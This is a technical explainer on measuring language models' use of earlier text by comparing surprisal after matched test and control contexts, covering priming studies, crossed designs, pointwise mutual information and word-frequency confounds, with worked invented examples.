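# Using surprisal differences between matched contexts to infer what a language model uses from earlier text

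## What surprisal is and what comparing two contexts measures

Given the start of a passage, a language model outputs a probability for each unit of text that could come next. These probabilities depend on the earlier text, but it is rarely obvious which of its features affect them. To find out, researchers place two different passages before the same sentence and measure the probability the model gives the sentence in each case. They usually report this as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. If the passages differ in only one feature, any change in surprisal must come from that feature. Researchers borrowed this design from psychology, where experimenters have used it on people since the early 1970s.

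### Tokens and conditional probability

A language model predicts text in tokens, each of which may be a whole word or part of one. Most models treat *the* as a single token and build a rarer word such as *coriander* from several. Every model has a fixed set of tokens, and at each position in a text it divides a total probability of 1 among them. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which a model with enough world knowledge puts more probability on "Paris" than on "Tokyo".

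Probabilities of this kind are conditional. The notation P(w | c) stands for the probability of w given the context c. Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, define a language model as a probability distribution over whole strings of tokens and obtain the conditional probability by division. Suppose, with invented figures, that one text in 1,000 begins with "The soup was" and one in 50,000 begins with "The soup was cold". Then P(cold | The soup was) is 1/50,000 divided by 1/1,000, which is 1/50. Multiplication goes the other way, from single tokens to longer stretches. For three tokens t₁, t₂ and t₃ after a context c,

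P(t₁ t₂ t₃ | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c t₁) × P(t₃ | c t₁ t₂).

Each token, once the model has scored it, joins the context for the next.

### Surprisal and bits

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its conditional probability:

S(w | c) = −log₂ P(w | c).

With a logarithm to base 2, the unit is the bit.

| Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1/4 | 2 bits |
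| 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 1/1,024 | 10 bits |

Each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprisal. Two surprisals that differ by 1 bit therefore correspond to probabilities that differ by a factor of two, whether those are 1/2 and 1/4 or one in a million and one in two million. A difference of d bits means a factor of 2 to the power d, so 3 bits means a factor of eight. Some papers use the natural logarithm, which gives surprisal in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

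The logarithm also turns the product above into a sum, so the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. This matters in practice because the probability of any particular sentence is very small. The sentences tested in *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) had a mean probability of around 10⁻¹⁸, which corresponds to about 60 bits.

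Hopton and colleagues used the multilingual model mGPT to compute the surprisal of two possible next words after "The soup was seasoned with". They got 2.96 bits for *salt* and 8.58 bits for *coriander*. The difference is 5.62 bits, so the model made *salt* about 49 times as probable as *coriander*. A comparison of contexts instead keeps the word the same and changes the text before it.

Katz points out that calling a model "surprised" refers to information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and doesn't imply human feeling. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) notes that a word's surprisal equals its contribution to the loss, the quantity that training on text reduces. Chat assistants are trained further with other objectives, which, as Hopton and colleagues observe, shifts their probabilities away from the frequencies of the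 original text. Their surprisals are still well defined but no longer reflect text prediction alone.

### The context effect

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model's predictions about a person depend on an earlier statement of that person's occupation. The target, the text whose surprisal is measured, is "She picked up her violin." The test context states an occupation related to the target, "Maria plays in an orchestra." The control context is similar but states an unrelated occupation, "Maria works in a bakery." The surprisals below are invented. They count each word as one token and exclude the full stop.

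| Word of the target | After the control context (bits) | After the test context (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| picked | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| up | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| her | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| violin | 9.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Whole target | 20.7 | 15.7 | 5.0 |

The context effect is the surprisal of the target after the control context minus its surprisal after the test context, here 20.7 − 15.7 = 5.0 bits. In symbols:

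context effect = S(target | control) − S(target | test) = log₂ [P(target | test) / P(target | control)].

The surprisal difference, control minus test, is positive when the target is more probable in the test context than in the control context, zero when it is equally probable in both, and negative when it is less probable in the test context. A difference of five bits means that the target's probability differs by a factor of 32. Papers that use log probabilities subtract in the opposite order, test minus control, which gives the same value. Others reverse the sign, so it is important to check the convention before comparing results across papers.

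The effect is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how likely the target was. With the invented numbers, the violin sentence has a probability of about one in 53,000 even after the orchestra context. The subtraction also doesn't separate a test context that raises the probability from a control context that lowers it. Part of the 5-bit effect may come from the bakery context making violins less probable than they would be after a neutral sentence.

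### Where the comparison comes from

Psychologists use the term priming for the effect of earlier material, called the prime, on the processing of later, related material. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed 12 high school students two strings of letters at a time, one above the other, and asked them to press "yes" if both were words. Some of the pairs were common associates, such as *bread* and *butter* or *nurse* and *doctor*. For the control pairs they shuffled the partners, which gave *bread* with *doctor* and *nurse* with *butter*. Correct "yes" responses took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs and 940 for unassociated ones. Both sets used the same words, so word length and frequency cannot explain the 85-millisecond difference.

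Researchers took longer to isolate the effect of sentence structure. In 1982 Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter telephoned shopkeepers and asked for their closing time. About 60% of those asked "At what time do you close?" answered with the preposition, as in "At five", compared with only 40% of those asked "What time do you close?" In *Thirty years of structural priming*, Dell and Ferreira (2016) note that the shopkeepers may have been repeating a word, a structure or both. They credit Kathryn Bock with the first controlled study of purely structural priming in speech, in 1986. Bock gave participants a sentence in one of two forms and then had them describe an unrelated picture. After a passive such as "the referee was punched by one of the fans", they were more likely to produce another passive, such as "a church is struck by lightning". The same happened with the choice between "giving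 a book to someone" and "giving someone a book". Many later experiments replicated the effect. Dell and Ferreira think its lasting importance is as a measure, because if one sentence primes another that shares only its structure, speakers must have some record of structure separate from words and meaning.

Applying the design to a language model requires a substitute for reaction time. Psycholinguists had already proposed that readers slow down in proportion to a word's surprisal, and *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* treats a model's surprisal as the analogue of reading time. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, took related and unrelated word pairs from a large database of human priming experiments and tested them on BERT, a 2018 model that fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides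 of it. For example, they put "airplane." or "table." before "I want to become a ___" and computed the context effect by subtracting the surprisal of *pilot* after the related word from its surprisal after the unrelated one. Both inputs begin with an extra word, so the subtraction cancels out the effect of merely having one. The context effect was positive mainly when the sentence allowed many words in the blank, and the related prime often made the target less probable when the sentence already strongly favored one word.

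Sinclair and colleagues did the same for whole sentences, using primes that have the same words and meaning but differ in structure. These measures correspond to comprehension priming in humans. *Structural Priming* (Pickering and Ferreira, 2008) defines the phenomenon to include both repeating a structure and processing it better. To measure production, experimenters instead have the model write its own continuation and count the structures in it, as *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) did.

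The analogy with people is imperfect because a participant in an experiment encounters the prime and the target at separate times, whereas a model receives them as one text. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) warns that the joined text may be unlike anything in ordinary writing and may affect the model unpredictably. "Airplane. I want to become a pilot" is a fair example. The subtraction removes the effect of this oddity only to the extent that the control context is equally odd.

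### Supplying a context and fine-tuning on it

Fine-tuning can also prime a model. It continues the model's training on new text, which changes its weights, the numerical parameters that stay fixed in ordinary use. To imitate how readers adapt to a text, van Schijndel and Linzen (2018), in *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading*, updated a model's weights after every sentence based on its prediction error on that sentence, and used the new weights for the next one. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, used this method in a priming experiment. They fine-tuned existing models on 20 sentences that shared a structure and then measured how much the surprisal of 50 other sentences dropped.

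A prime that only appears in the context does not change the model's weights. It affects the target through the activations, the temporary internal values that the model computes from its input, and its influence ends when it is removed from the input. This kind of adaptation is usually called in-context learning, and *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) describes a prime sentence as an in-context example for the task of repeating a structure.

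Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, compared the two procedures on the same kind of sentences. In one, they updated the weights on a single prime, and in the other, they placed the prime before the target. Less expected primes had larger effects in both, and when the prime was in the context, this pattern was stronger in larger models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model implicitly computes something like an error signal while it processes a context. Even if they are right, a drop in surprisal after fine-tuning reflects what a model can learn from the primes, whereas a context effect reflects how a model with fixed weights responds to the text in its context.

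Fine-tuning also requires a learning rate, which sets the size of each update and has no equivalent when the earlier text is given as context. Van Schijndel and Linzen varied it from 0.002 to 200. Adaptation to both words and structure worked best at around 2, and at 200 the model's predictions were useless. A failure to find priming with fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the learning rate was wrong. Prasad and colleagues found that surprisal dropped further for targets where it was high at the start, whatever their structure, and they had to correct for this statistically. The correction was needed because they compared different targets. As Sinclair and colleagues point out, comparing the same target's probability under two fine-tuned models would make it unnecessary.

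### Dependence and internal use

A context effect is direct evidence about whether a model's output depends on the relation between the earlier text and the target. A fixed model returns the same probabilities for the same input, apart from rounding, so a clear difference means that the output depends on something that differs between the two contexts. Researchers have to choose contexts that rule out differences other than the relation. Even then, the effect doesn't establish whether the model represents the relation internally and uses that representation to make its prediction. In the violin example, a model could produce all 5 bits from a link between the words *orchestra* and *violin*, without representing anything about Maria.

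Meyer and Schvaneveldt cautioned that their own finding of faster responses to *bread* and *butter* does not necessarily imply that people retrieve a word's meaning when they decide that it is a word. Responses could be faster simply because memory stores associated words close together.

Researchers can look inside a model in a way they can't with a person, often by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property in the model's activations. But Sinclair and colleagues caution that a probe may pick up information that plays no causal part in the model's predictions. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

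Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, first tests whether a discarded analysis of a sentence still affects what follows, then looks for which activations carry the influence. The primes are sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", in which *the deer* looks like the object of *hunted* until *ran* rules that out. Across 22 models, and against controls that account for punctuation and verb, such a prime raised the log odds of an object reading in a new, unrelated fragment by 0.72 nats on average, roughly doubling the odds. The output therefore depends on the discarded analysis. The probabilities don't show whether the influence runs through the activations for *the deer*, which the model computed before reaching *ran*, or through those for the later words. When Ding replaced the activations for *the deer*, almost all of the effect disappeared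 in the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

Ding also measured the surprisal of the word that rules out the object reading in a later sentence of the same type. The average effect was only 0.05 nats. Further analysis suggested that the leftover object reading and an adaptation towards the correct reading had opposite effects on surprisal, so a context effect close to zero does not by itself mean that the model makes no use of the earlier sentence.

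## Turning the question into a test context, a control context and a fixed target

To measure whether a model uses some property of earlier text, a researcher must first make the question more specific. They specify a relation that earlier text can have to a fixed target, then write a test context that has the relation and a control context that lacks it.

Suppose the question is whether a model keeps track of which way a person has turned. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) includes suitable sentences. The test context is "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left." The target, "The piano is right of Ali," describes where the piano ends up after that turn. The control context changes *left* to *right*, so the two contexts have the same length and differ in one word. Models tend to raise the probability of words that have already appeared, and the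 target repeats *right* from the control context. Repetition would therefore shrink the context effect, so it cannot explain a positive one.

The relation between the test context and the target has to be narrow enough that a control can remove it and leave everything else the same. Sinclair and colleagues wanted to know whether a model carries over the structure of a sentence independently of its words and meaning. Their test context, "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", shares its structure with the target, "The professor sent the tea to the band". The control, "A pilot bought an attorney a pie", has a different structure but describes the same event in almost the same words. If the control had been "A pilot slept", it would have been impossible to tell whether a positive effect came from the mention of a purchase, the length of the context or the structure.

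Some researchers use no context as the control. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the log probability of a sentence after a context and a query, and subtracts its log probability after the query alone. The difference includes everything the context contributes, even the effect of having more text. Pucci and colleagues, who count structures in the sentences that models write, use three baselines: no prime, a prime with neither structure ("Roger is lucky"), and a prime with the rival structure. Any preceding sentence could cause a rise over the no-prime baseline, and a preceding sentence about giving could cause a rise over "Roger is lucky". Only the rival-structure baseline isolates the choice between the two forms.

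### The contrast as a formula

With T for the target, the contrast in log probabilities is

context effect = log P(T | test) − log P(T | control).

When the test context and the target share a structure, Sinclair and colleagues call this log probability ratio the Priming Effect. They pair each target with ten primes, average the ten differences, and average the results over all targets. Averaging the logarithms gives less weight to extreme ratios than averaging the ratios themselves. If one prime makes the target four times as probable and another leaves it unchanged, the effects are 2 bits and 0 bits. Their mean is 1 bit, which corresponds to a factor of 2, whereas the mean of the two ratios is 2.5.

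Sinclair and colleagues relate the formula, a log probability ratio, to the log odds ratio, which Mahowald and colleagues used in 2016 to summarize experiments on human priming. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p. A whole sentence is so improbable that 1 − p is practically 1, so the two ratios are almost equal. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that their scores are directly comparable to the human ones. However, the two ratios describe different events, because a person in such an experiment chooses between two structures, whereas the model's figure is for one exact sentence among all possible sentences.

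The other statistic is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the same evidence. Here the evidence is the target, and the hypotheses are that the test context or the control context came before it. If the two contexts were equally likely beforehand, a context effect of 3 bits means that the model's probabilities make the test context eight times as likely as the control.

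### Fixing the context and varying the target

Many tests of language models do the reverse. They keep one context, follow it with two different targets, and check which one the model makes more probable. The trouble is that a target's log probability after a context is its log probability without the context plus whatever the context adds. For two targets T₁ and T₂ after a context C,

log P(T₁ | C) − log P(T₂ | C) = [log P(T₁) − log P(T₂)] + [what C adds to T₁ − what C adds to T₂].

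The first bracket does not depend on the context. When the target is fixed, log P(T) is the same in both contexts, so it cancels in the subtraction.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* how large the first bracket can be. They gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, the words "The bar closed because" and compared possible reasons. The model gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", although bars usually close at a fixed hour. The log probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16 and that of "it was 3:30AM" about −20, though the two mean nearly the same thing. Holtzman and colleagues then made the reason the context and "the bar closed" the target. The target's log probability was about −12 after either time, which was higher than after "it was crowded".

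Holtzman and colleagues did the same to a whole set of questions about causes and effects. In the original format, a score that ignored the question picked the right answer 55 to 57% of the time, because the right answers were slightly more probable in themselves. In the reversed format, it got exactly 50%. Reversing the format raised overall accuracy for four of the eight model sizes, lowered it for three and left it unchanged for one. They note that *so* and *because* are not perfect inverses and that the original phrasing was probably more natural. Fixing the target removes one way of scoring well without using the context, but it doesn't guarantee a better score.

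Recent models have the same problem. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on where emphasis belongs in a sentence. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Each of the 282 items had one context and two such targets. Pasternak also ran every item without its context, which should have brought scores down to chance, but the larger models still scored slightly but significantly above it. Some words attract emphasis in any context, as nouns do more than *the*, and the correct targets emphasized such words slightly more often than the incorrect ones. Scores were much higher with the contexts in place, so the models' output did depend on context, but the raw score combines that effect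 with the general tendency to emphasize certain words.

Pasternak also suspects that because models rarely put a word in capitals or boldface unprompted, the low probability of such marking may blur the comparison between two marked sentences. In the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which sentence was better gave far more correct answers than comparing the sentences' probabilities. When Pasternak replaced the usual marking with random strings of symbols, accuracy fell more for the probability comparison than for the direct question, as it should if the suspicion is right. The probability comparison still stayed above chance in every model.

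A researcher who has to compare different targets can try to correct for their prior probabilities. Prasad and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each drop in surprisal to the target's surprisal before fine-tuning, then subtracted the drop that the line predicted. This correction assumes that the relationship is linear and that the points scatter equally widely around the line at every level of prior surprisal (homoscedasticity). If the drops level off among the most surprising targets, the line predicts too large a drop for them, and subtracting it makes a rare structure look less affected than it was. If the scatter is unequal, a standard significance test will misjudge how certain the result is. Sinclair and colleagues found that neither assumption held in their experiments, so they compared two primes on a single target.

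### Two targets also differ in what they mean

A sentence's prior probability depends on its message as well as on how common its words are. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start from the idea that the probability of a sentence depends on how likely people are to express its message and on whether the wording is grammatical. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", since people write about men far more often than about anyone named Cordelia. For the same reason, a model that has learned the rule for *herself* may still assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" than to the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself".

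In symbols, a sentence s can arise from any message m, with grammar respected (g = 1) or broken (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording and that an error is rare, with a small probability ε. For a grammatical sentence the formula then reduces to log P(s) ≈ log P(m). For an ungrammatical sentence s′ that is one error away from the same message, it reduces to

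log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A,

where A collects quantities that they treat as constant across pairs. Subtracting one from the other cancels log P(m) and leaves only the cost of the error. If the two sentences have different messages, the difference between the messages' log probabilities stays in the result, and it can exceed the cost of an error. GPT-2, for instance, finds the grammatical "The moons emerge" more surprising than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom have occasion to mention several moons.

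Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2 (2019), Llama-3-70B (2024) and two models for Chinese.

The first prediction is that the log probabilities of the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence rise and fall together across pairs, because the two sentences in a pair share a message, and that this correlation is weaker when their messages differ more. Hu and colleagues estimated that difference with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that place sentences of similar meaning close together. Both parts of the prediction largely held in both languages.

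They also predicted that the gap in log probability within a pair would correlate with the gap in people's acceptability ratings for the two sentences, and it did in both English and Chinese. This correlation should again weaken as the messages diverge. It did in English, but not clearly in Chinese, where the test was weak because the set had only 213 items and a narrower spread of distances.

The third prediction is that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should overlap heavily in probability when they are pooled rather than paired, because the messages they express vary so much in probability. Hu and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one. For the pool as a whole, it never exceeded 0.75, even with scores adjusted for length and word frequency, while the models got about 80% of the matched pairs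 right. On this account, a model that has learned both the grammar and what people tend to write about should show this overlap, which critics had taken as evidence that probability is useless for studying grammar.

Later work supports both points. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that log probability does not reliably separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, although probes of the models' activations do so relatively well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) finds that the grammatical sentence in a pair still has the higher probability on average in every model it examines.

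When studying how a model uses context, we can and should keep both the message and the wording of the target constant. Studying grammar requires changing the target, so there we can only try to keep its message constant. If we compared the surprisal of "She picked up her violin" and "She picked up her rolling pin" after a sentence about an orchestra, the difference would also reflect how often people write about violins and rolling pins in general.

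### Crossing two contexts with two targets

Fixing the target removes differences between targets but not every difference between contexts. One context may make almost any following sentence more probable, perhaps because it reads more like ordinary prose and the other makes odd continuations more likely. A crossed design measures this general advantage by adding a second target. Context A is the test context and context B is the control for target A, and these roles are reversed for target B.

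Here is an invented example, in bits:

| | Surprisal after context A | Surprisal after context B | Context effect (control − test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 40.0 | 41.2 | 41.2 − 40.0 = +1.2 |
| Target B | 42.6 | 43.0 | 42.6 − 43.0 = −0.4 |

Running only the first row would have shown a clear effect of 1.2 bits, while running only the second would have suggested that the matching context raises surprisal. Comparing targets down a column has the same problem. Target A has the lower surprisal after both contexts, so the test would succeed with context A fixed and fail with context B fixed.

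To separate the influences, let *a* be the general advantage of context A, the number of bits by which it lowers the surprisal of any target compared with context B. Let *r* be the further reduction when context and target match, the effect of congruence. Each target also has a surprisal of its own, t_A or t_B. The four measurements are then:

| | After context A | After context B |
|---|---|---|
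| Target A | t_A − a − r | t_A |
| Target B | t_B − a | t_B − r |

Subtracting within each row cancels t_A and t_B:

effect on target A = r + a = 1.2

effect on target B = r − a = −0.4.

Averaging these two lines gives r = 0.4 bits, and halving their difference gives a = 0.8 bits. Matching the context to the target makes the target about 1.3 times as probable. Context A makes either target about 1.7 times as probable as context B does, whether or not it matches the target.

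*What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) was an early application of this design to language models. In "I know what Ann bought yesterday", the word *what* stands for the missing object of *bought*. If *that* replaces *what*, the gap after *bought* is odd. If *what* stays but the gap is filled, as in "I know what Ann bought a hat yesterday", the sentence is also ungrammatical. The experiment tested sentences with and without such a word, each with and without a gap, and computed a difference of differences in surprisal, which statisticians call an interaction. This is the sum of the two context effects, so it is twice their mean, and readers need to check which of the two a paper reports. In the invented example, the interaction is 0.8 bits, which equals the general advantage of context A only by coincidence.

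Ivanova and colleagues crossed two contexts with two targets in each of their test's 4,374 items. The piano item also has the target "The piano is left of Ali", which matches the context in which Ali turns right. A model earns a full point if each target is more probable after its own context than after the other, and half a point if only one is. It therefore gets half a point if the same context makes both targets more probable, and guessing also earns half a point on average. In 2024 the best of 20 open models scored 0.80 and people scored 0.95.

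Scoring by points this way ignores how large the effects are. The invented example would earn half a point, no better than guessing, even though congruence lowers surprisal by 0.4 bits on average. Scoring by points is safer when a few items have enormous effects, but it can miss a small effect of congruence when there is also a large general advantage.

One could easily cross Pasternak's questions and answers by adding the question "What did Phil give to the senator?", for which BOOK is the right word to emphasize, and comparing each answer's probability after the two questions. The improbability of capital letters would then cancel out in each comparison, as would any preference for emphasizing one noun over the other.

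### Symmetrical, asymmetrical and biased results

Very different pairs of effects can have the same mean. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports the two parts of the interaction separately instead of combining them, because nearly all of the combined value may come from one part. Sinclair and colleagues call a result symmetrical if both effects are positive, asymmetrical if one is positive and the other close to zero, and biased if one is positive and the other negative. The invented pairs below all have the same mean.

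| Pattern | Effect on target A (bits) | Effect on target B (bits) | Mean | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Asymmetrical | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Biased | +1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Sinclair and colleagues accept symmetrical results as evidence of priming. They also accept asymmetrical results to some extent, partly because these are common in people. They don't accept biased results, such as the one they found in the smallest version of DialoGPT, a model fine-tuned on conversations. In that model, a passive prime raised the probability of an active target more than an active prime did. They compare such a model to one that always prefers a plural verb, whatever the subject, and so can't be said to have learned agreement.

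The arithmetic of the crossed design is more lenient, because it gives 0.4 bits of congruence in the biased row as well. That figure depends on the assumption that the general advantage and the effect of congruence are each the same size for both targets. The four measurements cannot test this assumption, because the derivation has four unknowns, which can fit any four numbers exactly. The same measurements would arise if context A had no general advantage and matching lowered the surprisal of target A by 1.2 bits but raised that of target B by 0.4 bits. The 0.4-bit congruence figure would then be the mean of two opposite effects and would not describe either target.

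A third target that has the relation to neither context can help decide between these explanations. If context A has a general advantage of 0.8 bits, this target should also be about 0.8 bits less surprising after context A than after context B. If its surprisal is the same after both, the advantage is not general, and the two effects have to be treated as separate results.

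## Removing word frequency from the comparison

Language models give common words a higher probability than rare ones in almost any context. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models taken during training. They predicted the log probability of each word from its overall frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance early in training, when frequency had its strongest effect, and at least half of it at every stage after the first steps. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the four preceding words warranted. Any comparison of surprisals may therefore partly reflect word frequency, unless the design removes its effect.

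### Splitting surprisal into frequency and association

The unigram surprisal of a word is its surprisal from overall frequency alone:

U(w) = −log₂ P(w),

where P(w) is the word's share of all words. According to wordfreq, a software package that combines counts from sources such as Wikipedia, subtitles, news and books, *salt* has a unigram surprisal of 14.62 bits (about one word in 25,000) and *coriander* has 20.10 bits (about one in 1.1 million).

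Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how far a context c moves a word from this base rate:

PMI(w; c) = log₂ [P(w | c) / P(w)].

It is positive if the context makes the word more probable than its frequency alone would, and negative if the context makes it less probable. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, which gives the identity that Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, use to connect the two measures:

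PMI(w; c) = U(w) − S(w | c), and therefore S(w | c) = U(w) − PMI(w; c).

Substituting this into the context effect for a fixed target w gives

S(w | control) − S(w | test) = [U(w) − PMI(w; control)] − [U(w) − PMI(w; test)] = PMI(w; test) − PMI(w; control).

The unigram surprisal is the same in both brackets, so it cancels exactly. In a longer target, each word's unigram surprisal cancels in the same way.

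In this example, mGPT gives *salt* a surprisal of 2.96 bits after "The soup was seasoned with", and we use an invented value of 7.00 bits after "The soup was served with". The table uses two estimates of how common *salt* is, one from wordfreq and one that Hopton and colleagues obtained from mGPT.

| Bits | With wordfreq | With mGPT's own frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram surprisal of *salt* | 14.62 | 19.63 |
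| PMI after "seasoned with" | 11.66 | 16.67 |
| PMI after "served with" | 7.62 | 12.63 |
| Context effect | 4.04 | 4.04 |

The two estimates differ by 5 bits, yet the context effect is the same. It can also be computed as 7.00 − 2.96, without estimating frequency.

### Comparing different targets

When the target words differ, the result can depend on how their frequencies are estimated. After "seasoned with", *coriander* is 5.62 bits more surprising than *salt*. Using wordfreq, Hopton and colleagues get a PMI of 11.66 bits for *salt* and 11.52 for *coriander*. By this estimate, the context raises the probability of both words by almost the same factor, and nearly all of the difference in surprisal comes from *coriander* being rarer. With mGPT's own frequencies, the PMIs are 16.67 and 22.94 bits, so the context multiplies the probability of *coriander* by a factor 77 times as large as the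 factor for *salt*. The choice of estimate can also change the sign of the PMI. For *soup* after *The*, it is −1.88 bits with wordfreq and +3.42 with the model's frequencies.

Hopton and colleagues propose three principles for estimating unigram surprisal in research on reading. The estimate should be close to the word's true frequency in the kind of text the corpus represents (the best estimate principle). It should reflect what people expect (cognitive plausibility), so film subtitles may be a better source than edited prose. It should also come from the same model as the surprisal in context (consistent distribution). The first two principles can conflict, since the most accurate count of what people write may not match what readers expect. When studying a model itself rather than its resemblance to people, consistency matters most and cognitive plausibility matters little.

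Nobody can compute a model's unigram probabilities exactly, because that would mean summing over every text it could produce. The simplest approximation is to have the model write many texts and count the words, but rare words make this impractical. In each of the eleven languages that Hopton and colleagues studied, some words in their reading materials never appeared in 10 million sampled texts, and in Finnish more than half were missing.

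Their better estimator uses the same sampled texts. It adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the word in question at every point where a new word could begin, then divides the total by the number of words sampled. Every such point contributes to the estimate, even if the model generated a different word there. With equal numbers of samples, the variance was 10 to 13 times lower than with counting, but the computation took longer. For 500 samples, a one-token word took 86 seconds instead of 4, and a four-token word took 330.

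Lower variance also reduces a bias: because the negative logarithm is convex, noisy probability estimates make words look rarer on average than they are. Suppose that a word's true probability is 1/8 and that an estimator returns 1/16 half the time and 3/16 the other half. The estimates average 1/8, but their surprisals, 4 and 2.42 bits, average 3.21 bits instead of 3.

The figures from mGPT still need caution because they depend on a sample of the model's own text. The texts that this multilingual model writes from scratch lean towards Hebrew, Greek and Russian, which makes English words look rare. Switching from wordfreq to mGPT adds 5.0 bits to *salt* and 11.4 to *coriander*, which puts *coriander* at about one word in three billion. The lean towards other languages can't fully explain this, since it would add the same number of bits to both words. A word like *coriander* probably gets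 most of its probability from a few kinds of text, such as recipes, and a small sample may contain none. Hopton and colleagues recognize both problems and offer a variant that samples separately within languages. For a question about English, a PMI of 22.94 bits is probably too high.

### A case where frequency explained the result

Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, reexamined a finding based on comparing different words. Words that people rate as novel metaphors tend to have high surprisal, and this correlation is stronger for small models than for large ones. One could conclude that readers find a metaphor novel because it is unpredictable in context, and that small models predict text more like people do.

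Momen and Zarrieß studied 15,155 words used metaphorically in real sentences, each with a novelty score based on human ratings. They computed each word's surprisal with eight sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and with 154 training checkpoints of the smallest. They also measured each word's rarity using both wordfreq and Pythia's training data. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the words in the same order.

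| Measure | Correlation with novelty | Correlation with rarity in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity according to wordfreq | 0.66 | |
| Rarity in training data | 0.63 | 1 |
| Surprisal, 70 million parameters, fully trained | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Surprisal, 12 billion parameters, fully trained | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Surprisal, 70 million parameters, training step 128 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Rarity predicted novelty better than any model's surprisal did, and surprisal predicted novelty best when it was closest to rarity. The smallest model's surprisal almost matched rarity as a predictor at training step 128 of about 143,000, when the model had learned little beyond how common each word is. This fits the pattern Michaelov and colleagues found in every model they tested, where predictions first follow word frequency and only later follow longer sequences of words.

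The published correlations also determine how much of the link between surprisal (S) and novelty (N) remains when rarity (R) is held constant. The partial correlation is

(r_SN − r_SR × r_RN) / √[(1 − r_SR²)(1 − r_RN²)].

For the smallest model after full training, the partial correlation is (0.453 − 0.606 × 0.633) / √(0.633 × 0.599), or 0.11. For the largest it is 0.05. Frequency therefore accounts for most of the original correlation, though perhaps not all of it.

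Using the same target word in both contexts would have avoided the problem. A researcher could measure the surprisal of *danced* in a sentence about a couple and in one about water, then test whether the increase predicts how novel people find the second use. This would require new sentences and ratings, because the existing data do not contain such pairs.

### Why subtracting frequency is not enough

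When the targets have to differ, subtracting unigram surprisal, which means using PMI in place of surprisal, still leaves word frequency in the measure. Opedal and colleagues show this with their reading materials, where unigram surprisal had a correlation of 0.57 with surprisal in context and 0.52 with PMI.

PMI is unigram surprisal minus surprisal, so if surprisal rises on average by *b* bits for each additional bit of unigram surprisal, PMI rises by 1 − *b* bits. PMI is therefore independent of frequency only if *b* is exactly 1. The positive correlation between unigram surprisal and PMI means that *b* was below 1 in these texts. Rare words had higher surprisal than common ones, but the gap was smaller than the gap in unigram surprisal because rare words tended to occur in contexts that made them more likely.

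Opedal and colleagues therefore subtract only the part of surprisal that frequency predicts. With both variables centered on their means, their orthogonalized surprisal is

S(w | c) − b × U(w), where b = Cov(S, U) / Var(U).

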